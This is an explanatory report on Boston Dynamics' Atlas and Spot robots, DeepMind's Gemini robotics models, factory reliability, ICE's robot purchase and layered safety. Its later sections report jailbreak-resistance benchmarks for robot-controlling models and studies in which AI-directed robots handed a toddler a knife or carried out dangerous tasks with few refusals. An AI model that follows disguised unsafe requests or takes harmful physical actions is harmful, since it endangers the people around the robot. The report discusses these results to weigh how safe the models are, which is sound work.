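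### What Atlas does in Georgia

Atlas began practising at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah before the partnership existed. *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, a *60 Minutes* report from CBS News the night before the announcement, showed it learning to sort roof racks for the assembly line. Atlas must have been running software that Boston Dynamics had developed without DeepMind's new models.

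Hyundai's robot training centre opened on the plant's grounds in September 2026. Atlas has started learning to prepare car parts there and arrange them in the order of assembly, according to 虎嗅网. The training is for regular work that Hyundai plans to start in 2028. Hyundai has not published how many robots are at the centre, how many parts they move in an hour or how often they fail.

Boston Dynamics' Orbit program connects its robots to a factory's management system, assigns their tasks and records their work. A separate AI model decides how Atlas bends and grips, and the companies have not disclosed which one they use at the training centre. It could be a successor to the network from the Toyota project, an early Gemini model or both in turn. It is safest to assume that Atlas mostly runs Boston Dynamics' own software, because the company had it working at the plant before 2026 and nobody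 has announced a replacement.

Boston Dynamics expects to teach one Atlas a skill and then copy that skill to a whole fleet, which would spread the cost of teaching over hundreds of robots. 虎嗅网 argues that the company's real test is how much adjustment each new part, rack or factory requires.

### Figure and Agility

Two other American humanoids have longer work records. Figure 02 ran for about 1,250 hours over ten months at BMW's South Carolina plant and helped build more than 30,000 X3 cars, Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports. It handled 90,000 parts, or about one every 50 seconds of operation. Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, which are reusable plastic boxes, in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO.

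| Robot | Place | Amount of work reported | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 | BMW, South Carolina | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | Not in 虎嗅网's account |
| Digit | GXO warehouse | Over 100,000 totes | Not in 虎嗅网's account |
| Apollo 2 | Mercedes-Benz, Hungary and Germany | Not disclosed | 96% |
| Atlas | Hyundai, Georgia | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

A large count of placed parts shows that the robot kept working for months, which a short trial cannot show, but it doesn't show how many parts the robot dropped or how often a worker had to help. If Figure 02 had succeeded 96% of the time, it would have failed about 3,750 times while making 90,000 successful placements, and BMW would have needed someone nearby all day. BMW presumably would not have accepted that for ten months, so Figure 02 was probably more than 96% reliable at its particular job.

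Both robots did repetitive work. Totes have standard dimensions and handles, and Figure 02 loaded the same few kinds of part. Their records show that a humanoid can do one narrow job for a long time. Hyundai wants Atlas to move from one job to another, but none of the four robots has a public record of doing that in a factory.

### What 96% means on a production line

Suppose a robot places one part a minute for eight hours. It makes 480 attempts in a shift. If n is the number of attempts and p is the success rate, the expected number of failures is

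n × (1 − p)

At a 96% success rate, 480 attempts a shift produce about 19 failures (480 × 0.04). At 99.9%, there is about one failure every two shifts. Jobs with several steps are harder because one failure can spoil the whole job. If each of k steps succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, the chance that every step succeeds is p^k, so a five-step job at 96% per step succeeds about 82% of the time.

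| Success rate per attempt | Failures in 480 attempts | Chance that five steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 19.2 | 82% |
| 99% | 4.8 | 95% |
| 99.7% | 1.4 | 98.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 99.5% |

One worker looking after ten robots with a 96% success rate would have to deal with a failure every two and a half minutes. At 99.7%, the figure a speaker in Boston Dynamics' own discussion gave for today's factory lines, there would be a failure every 33 minutes. The worker would spend most of their time picking up brackets at the 96% rate, but the robots could save a good deal of labour at 99.7%.

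Real failures are seldom independent, because a bent bracket or a badly lit bin can cause several in a row. They may therefore be concentrated in a few jobs, leaving more jobs without any failures than the 82% suggests. Failures also vary in their consequences. A bracket that falls back into the bin delays the work by a few seconds, but a wrong bracket that stays in the tray may stop the line or end up in a car. 虎嗅网 points out that a mistake by a heavy humanoid can also damage equipment or hurt someone, whereas a wrong answer from Alexa only annoys the user.

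A robot can make up for many of its failures if it notices them and tries again. With perfect checking and one more independent attempt, a 96% success rate would rise to 99.84%, or less than one failure a shift. In DeepMind's tests, however, ER 2 correctly judged from video whether a task had succeeded only 82.4% of the time. If it were equally accurate on brackets, for both successful and failed attempts, it would catch about 16 of the 19 failures, and a second try would correct nearly all of these, leaving about four. It would also raise false alarms over about 81 correctly placed parts, and the robot would waste time on each.

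ER 2 does better at some related tasks. It found the moment when an event happened with 91.3% accuracy, and was off by 0.96 seconds on average, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. It was worse at estimating a job's progress, choosing the correct stage out of five 57.4% of the time. A factory could also check the trays more simply, with a scale or a fixed camera over each slot. An ER model was tracking the work at Mercedes-Benz, so the 96% may already include second attempts, which would leave less to gain from retrying.

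A 96% success rate would therefore be too low for Atlas to work unattended at Hyundai's pace, although it is a respectable result for a trial. The models now provide much of what was missing in 2016, but they are not yet reliable enough.

### The argument about touch

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks doubts that the present approach will ever produce skilled hands. Brooks is a former MIT professor who has sold robots to both homes and factories as a co-founder of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba, and Rethink Robotics, the maker of Baxter.

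Brooks starts his argument with the human hand, which has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip. In an experiment he describes, a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to pick up and light a match, although their eyes and muscles worked normally. Most humanoid developers train their robots on camera images and joint movements. Brooks thinks these recordings leave out the information that makes people dexterous, and that collecting more of them won't supply it. He adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture and prepare that kind of data, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch.

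The training methods for Atlas and similar robots support part of this. Neither the network that Boston Dynamics built with Toyota's institute nor the Gemini model in *CLIFT* received touch data, and Atlas's remote operators have trouble controlling its grip. A network that learns by imitating operators who cannot feel the part has no good examples of how hard to squeeze it.

DeepMind's July scores also fit his argument. Apollo 2 failed more often than it succeeded at screwing in a bulb and sealing a ziplock bag, which both depend on feeling when two parts have engaged.

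Newer evidence suggests that broad intelligence does not bring physical precision. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists? (2026)* describes tests of ten general-purpose AI models, including Gemini 4 Argon, as controllers of simulated robots. In one task, the robot had to push a charger's plug into a socket, and none of the ten recorded attempts succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon turned the plug to within 4 degrees of the correct angle, well inside the limit, but left it almost 16 cm from the correct position, far outside the limit of half a centimetre.

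The plug result came from one setup of one simulated task, and Argon is not a VLA. In DeepMind's own tests, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded at precise insertion 89.6% of the time with simple grippers. The plug result is therefore mainly evidence against the idea that a capable enough general model could run a robot without special training. It doesn't show that trained robot models lack precision, and it has little to do with touch, since a person could see that the plug was 16 cm off.

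DeepMind's test of picking up a pastry with tongs is the best evidence against Brooks's view that training data has to include touch. A person using tongs feels the pastry only through the metal, and has to squeeze hard enough to lift it without crushing it. The success rate on this task rose from 5% to 100%. If version 2.5 learned it from cameras and joint positions alone, as the *CLIFT* model learned its tasks, then vision can replace touch in more jobs than Brooks expects. But DeepMind may have used the touch sensors in some of its robot hands, which would support Brooks's view.

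Brooks's argument about hands is strongest for component assembly, which Hyundai wants Atlas to do by 2030. A worker who fits a connector feels it click, and often can't see it because a hand or a panel is in the way. Atlas has three digits on each hand, and there is no published evidence yet that it can do this sort of work. Sorting brackets or roof racks, which Hyundai plans for 2028, takes little fine touch, so Atlas could start that job on time even if Brooks is entirely right.

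### How fast the models are improving

A success rate from July may be badly out of date by December, given how much the ER model improved in three and a half months. DeepMind tested two versions of it in the same way, which makes them easier to compare than the VLAs. Version 1.6, from April 2026, scored 48.6% when directing a VLA on a real robot, and ER 2, from July, scored 60%. The score for judging progress rose from 42.7% to 57.4%.

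General AI models are also speeding up robot development. 智东西 reports that DeepMind used Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of practice variations. Argon also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested possible causes, and tested corrections in simulation and on real robots. This reduces the need for recordings from real robots.

The last few percentage points of a robot's success rate may take longer to gain than the first. Utomo quotes a roboticist on the forum Hacker News who wrote that folding T-shirts successfully 90% of the time is easy, but that reaching 99%, or folding them quickly, is far more complex. To reach 90%, a programmer can have the robot let the cloth hang still and look for its corners. The remaining failures come from unusual cases, and each may need its own data.

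To get from 96% to 99.7%, a robot has to cut its failures from 40 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, about thirteenfold. By a rough calculation, this would take just over a year, until about the end of 2027, if failures halved every three and a half months. The ER model improved more slowly. Its score with a real robot rose from 48.6% in April to 60% in July, which reduced its shortfall from 100% by 22%. At that pace, getting from 96% to 99.7% would take about three years, until late 2029. The two tests measure different things, and progress might speed up or stall, so neither date is a forecast. But Hyundai's planned start in 2028 falls between them, and unless the models improve at close to the faster rate, the company will have to keep people beside its first Atlas robots to deal with the failures.

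## Military, police and safety concerns, then and now

In 2016 Google's publicists did not want people to link the company with a humanoid robot that some viewers found threatening. Boston Dynamics' robots still attract protests, but the protesters now blame Boston Dynamics rather than Google. The image problem now falls mostly on Boston Dynamics' current owner, and Google, which has dropped its rule against AI for weapons, also seems less sensitive to it. Concern about physical safety has grown since 2016 and does involve Google, because its model may soon control a heavy robot near factory workers.

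### The 2022 pledge

Boston Dynamics stopped relying on defence contracts once it had products to sell, but it kept selling to governments. In November 2019 the Massachusetts State Police became the first police force to use Spot. The art collective MSCHF bought a Spot, put a paintball gun on it and, in February 2021, let people control it over the internet. Boston Dynamics reportedly shut the robot down remotely. The stunt was harmless, but it showed how easily a buyer could arm the product.

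On 6 October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers published an open letter against arming robots. Axios first reported the letter in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022). The signers gave a loss of consumer trust as one reason. They also feared that "untrustworthy people" would use robots to invade civil rights or threaten others, according to Fortune (2022).

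The pledge is narrow. Robotics and Automation News' *Open letter* reports that the signers promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software they develop for advanced robotics. They also said that they would review customers' intended uses "when possible", and that they took no issue with existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. Unarmed robots can therefore watch people for the police or carry supplies for an army without breaking the pledge. In a statement on the pledge, Boston Dynamics said it was committed to working with police departments and military agencies "charged with keeping the public safe" (RoboticsTomorrow's *Boston Dynamics and Others Pledge not to Weaponize Robots in Open Letter* (2022)).

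In 2026 Semafor reported that Boston Dynamics had dropped a sale of Spot to a firm that supplies police departments. The robots could have carried flash-bangs, devices that stun people with light and noise, for use against armed or barricaded suspects. The company's ethics committee and employees disagreed about how its pledge against weaponizing robots applied to the sale. The committee had approved the deal, partly because it could make such situations safer for officers. Employees objected at a companywide meeting that Boston Dynamics could not control how the police used the robots, and the company soon backed out. A spokesperson said the sale had risked "undermining our anti-weaponization pledge".

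The pledge is also hard to enforce after a robot is sold. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, signed it too. Jason Fiorillo, Boston Dynamics' chief legal officer, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that a robot dog sold in the United States with a flamethrower was "obviously" a rebranded Unitree machine (Fiorillo (2026), in *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo*). He was speaking about a competitor, and Unitree may have had no part in adding the flamethrower, but the same could happen to a Spot.

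### Four robots for immigration enforcement

In late August 2026, a planning document showed that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, intended to spend up to $2 million on Spot robots. On 8 September, about 300 Boston Dynamics employees petitioned their managers to cancel the sale. They wrote that they could not be proud of work used by "a government agency that brutalizes civilians".

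ICE signed the order 17 days later. Wriston and Chapin (2026), in *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company*, found the contract record. The seller is RADeCO, a distributor that sells a modified Spot under the name Cerberus. ICE paid $1,304,296 for four robots without seeking competing bids. Each cost about $326,000, more than four times Spot's original list price, because RADeCO adds thermal cameras, long-range radio equipment and sensors for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. The record assigns the robots to ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs.

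Protesters gathered on 19 September outside Boston's Museum of Science, which exhibits a Spot, and held two more protests at Boston Dynamics' headquarters in October. Campaigners also want Massachusetts to take back a $25 million tax credit it awarded to the company. In their statement, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, they warn that the robots can attack people with "toxic irritants". The equipment Wriston and Chapin describe detects such substances and does not spray them.

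In 2025 ICE raided Hyundai's Georgia site, where Atlas is now in training, and detained 475 workers, most of them South Korean. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the petitioning employees also cited this raid. It counts more than 300 signers, about a fifth of their company's staff. Managers told them the sale would stand.

A Boston Dynamics spokesperson told The Boston Globe that it was false to suggest the robots would support detentions or deportations. The company's contract lists "immigration enforcement" and "detention" among the missions in which the robots will make officers safer, but the spokesperson called this language boilerplate.

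The choice of equipment partly supports the company's account. An agency that wanted a robot only to follow people would have little use for a nuclear detector, and *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026) reports that ICE plans to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the Mexican border. But ICE has not ruled out the uses that Boston Dynamics denies. When FedScoop asked about the robots for *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, a spokesperson said the agency wanted its officers to have the tools to "safely arrest and remove" immigrants it regards as criminals. If a Spot checks a house for danger and officers then go in to arrest someone, the robot has supported a detention, even though it only carried a camera.

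Boston Dynamics requires police and other public safety users in the United States to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). The company also says it will not work with anyone who breaks privacy or civil rights laws. It did not answer when asked what happens to a customer who violates these terms.

Patrick Eddington, a civil liberties specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, doubts that the terms would help anyone in the field. He told FedScoop that if officers used robots to corral migrants, the robot's operator could stop and a court might punish the agency later, but the manufacturer could do nothing at that moment. The paintball robot is a partial counterexample, since Boston Dynamics apparently could disable it. But Eddington argues that the government chooses the network its robots run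 on, and an agency can choose one that the company cannot reach.

Boston Dynamics gave up the flash-bang deal but kept this one. Its pledge covers weapons, and the ICE robots carry none, so cancelling would have meant refusing a lawful customer over its conduct. Money can hardly have been the reason, since the whole order equals about 1.2% of the company's 2025 revenue and much of it pays for RADeCO's additions. Federal goodwill may have mattered more. In June Fiorillo had asked Congress for tax incentives, limits on Chinese robots and early purchases by government agencies. Publicly refusing to supply the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, would have made those harder to get. This is an inference, as the company has not explained its decision in these terms.

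### Google's own rule on weapons

Google wrote its first public rule on weapons a year after it agreed to sell Boston Dynamics. Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In June 2018 the company published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that broke international norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

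On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that AI had become a general technology used by billions of people, and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should win that competition, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not name any use it will refuse.

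The 2018 principles would have allowed Google to work on Atlas, because a humanoid that sorts car parts is not a weapon. But this change suggests that the company had become less afraid of military associations. It had not wanted new defence contracts for Boston Dynamics, but by 2025 two of its most senior people were publicly arguing for national security work.

Some Google employees disagree. More than 900 signed a petition in February 2026 asking the company to end its contracts with ICE and the US border agency (Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026)). Semafor reported that hundreds of DeepMind workers in Britain voted to form a union later that year, partly because of Google's dealings with the US military. If Google still owned Boston Dynamics, the Spot sale would have given these employees another grievance. As it is, FedScoop, NHPR, and Wriston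 and Chapin all covered the sale without mentioning Google.

The January 2026 partnership announcement sets no limits on use and leaves each company's existing rules in place. Boston Dynamics' ban on weapons would presumably cover Atlas, a general-purpose robot. Google's main published limit is about accidents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for its planning model, tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

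Read literally, that condition would rule out most of what Hyundai wants from Atlas, because a humanoid that strong could injure someone if it malfunctioned. Boston Dynamics may have separate terms as a partner. Hyundai could also meet the condition by building in other safety systems that protect people even when the model is wrong.

### Layers of protection

Google DeepMind's approach to safety depends on several such systems, which its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only if the holes line up.

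If a worker walks up behind Atlas while it is carrying a heavy part to a rack, the lowest safety layer is in the robot's own controller. Engineers can cap the speed and force of each joint there, and the cap applies whatever commands the vision-language-action (VLA) model sends. A laser scanner can also trigger a stop without any AI model.

The next layer is the ER model, which checks the camera images for people. According to Google, ER 2 halts a humanoid when someone is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear. The ER model also checks whether an action makes sense. If the next step is to put the part down where the worker is standing, the model should block it.

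The layers differ in speed, which determines how much space the robot needs. In a simplified version of a formula that safety engineers use, the robot has to start stopping when a person is still at least this far away:

S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B

Here v_h is the person's walking speed, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second and slows evenly to a stop in half a second, over 25 cm. With a scanner that reacts in a tenth of a second, S is about 1.3 metres. If a large model needs a full second to detect the person, S is almost 3.7 metres, and few factory aisles have room for that. An ER model is therefore useful as an extra safety check but a poor choice for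 the main one.

Stopping is also more complicated for a humanoid than for an arm bolted to the floor. An arm can lock its brakes and cut its power. If Atlas cut its power mid-step, the robot, which weighs about 90 kg, would fall over, along with anything it was carrying. It has to keep balancing while it stops, so the software that keeps it upright becomes part of the safety system. Even if the robot stopped walking in time, it could fall and hit someone standing within two metres.

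### What the ASIMOV tests measure

DeepMind tests its models' judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. It tests whether models understand common-sense facts about danger, for example that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a robot should not hand a hot cup of coffee to a child.

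ASIMOV-Agentic, from July 2026, tests an ER model that is directing a robot. Parada said the benchmark measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts when a task is impossible, and requests human help when uncertain. With the heavy box, a model could now fail in a new way. It might correctly identify 60 kg as too heavy for the robot but still approve the lift, because it had read the weight on a label several steps earlier. Neither of Google's announcements gives a score for this benchmark.

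ASIMOV-Jailbreak followed on 10 November. A jailbreak is an instruction written to get round a model's safety training, and this benchmark tests models with unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. Google reported 99.5% resistance to jailbreaks for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes noted that Google did not identify the 99.5% as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, so the figures may come from another test.

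The difference is large, whatever the test was. At 82% resistance, about one attempt in six succeeds, compared with one in 200 at 99.5%. But the less resistant model, ER 2, directed the robot in the Mercedes-Benz trials. Probably few people would try to trick a robot sorting brackets inside a car plant, so this weakness would matter more in a shop or a home.

Researchers outside Google have found that AI models behave less safely when controlling a robot than their written answers suggest. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always made safe choices when they read about a situation, but when they controlled a simulated robot in it, they often made mistakes about their surroundings. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed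 the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in real use.

In RoboHarm, a September 2026 test with real robot arms, the company Robocurve asked three AI models, none of them Google's, to do five deliberately dangerous tasks. It recorded only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials. Twenty of the refusals came from one model on one task, according to *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026). If the trials were divided evenly, that model refused that task every time and almost nothing else. This looks more like sensitivity to one kind of request than a general ability to recognize danger.

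These results are a reason for caution about ASIMOV scores, although they don't show that Gemini models would do equally badly. ASIMOV is also of limited use for estimating how often a robot would hurt someone in a factory. It tests the model's decisions, but injuries also depend on whether the camera detects the person, the command arrives in time and the robot keeps its footing on an oily floor.

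Rare failures are difficult to measure. Suppose ER 2 stopped the robot correctly in all of 1,000 test approaches. By a standard rule of thumb, its true failure rate would be at most 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If 50 people a day walked up to each of a plant's 100 robots, there would be 5,000 approaches, and the perfect test score would be consistent with as many as 15 missed stops a day. Most of them would hurt nobody, but a safety manager would still want a scanner or a fence as well.

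### Standards for robots that balance

Engineers wrote ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, for machines that stay upright when their power goes off. In 2025 a working group at ISO, the international standards body, began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must balance actively. Specialists from Boston Dynamics and Agility have taken part. ISO standards usually take about three years, so this one could arrive around 2028, when Atlas is due to start regular work in Georgia. Hyundai may have to design the first work areas for Atlas before it knows the final requirements.

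China has moved faster, at least on paper. According to Fiorillo, a government committee on humanoids, formed in November 2025 with the heads of Unitree and AgiBot as co-chairs, had released a six-part national standard by March 2026. Official media called it a "top-level design" for the whole industry. That sounds more like a framework for later rules than a tested way to stop a humanoid without it falling on someone.

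Fiorillo asked Congress to override state laws with one national framework for safety standards, testing and commercial use. He argued that differing state requirements would slow the industry and undermine public confidence. A single set of rules would be easier for manufacturers to follow, but it could also prevent states from setting stricter limits. In August 2026, Massachusetts, where Boston Dynamics is based, passed a law restricting immigration enforcement.

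### Does factory work answer the objection?

For Atlas, the case for Google's present position is fairly strong. The robot's first job is to put car parts in order, its first large customer is the owner of Boston Dynamics, and Boston Dynamics bans weapons. Defenders of police robots can also point to lives that Spot may have saved. According to the testimony, one Spot "has even taken bullets in the line of duty", and those shots might otherwise have hit an officer.

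Critics can reply that Spot started out in much the same way. Boston Dynamics sold it mainly as an inspection tool for industrial sites, and within seven years of the first leases it was on its way to ICE's tactical office. Fiorillo himself called such robots "dual-use" and told Congress that a robot agile enough for complex environments "will eventually be useful in the battlefield". He had a reason to stress military value because he was arguing for government support, but his technical point is sound, since a humanoid that can carry a 50 kg part through a factory could also carry ammunition on a base.

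The critics are right about Spot, and their prediction about Atlas is reasonable but so far unconfirmed. Factory work reduces the risk for now because Hyundai fills its own orders before selling to outsiders. The published limits reduce it less, because they forbid arming the robot but don't restrict who may buy it. The ICE sale shows that Boston Dynamics will keep a lawful government customer even when a fifth of its staff object.

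Google is already a little closer to this problem than coverage of the ICE sale suggests, because the code from its popcorn demonstration is public and developers can use it to connect ER 2 to a Spot. There is no evidence that ICE has done so or plans to. Nothing in the partnership announcement or Google's current principles would clearly forbid selling a government agency an unarmed Atlas that runs on a Gemini model. Such a sale would again associate Google with a robot that frightened people.
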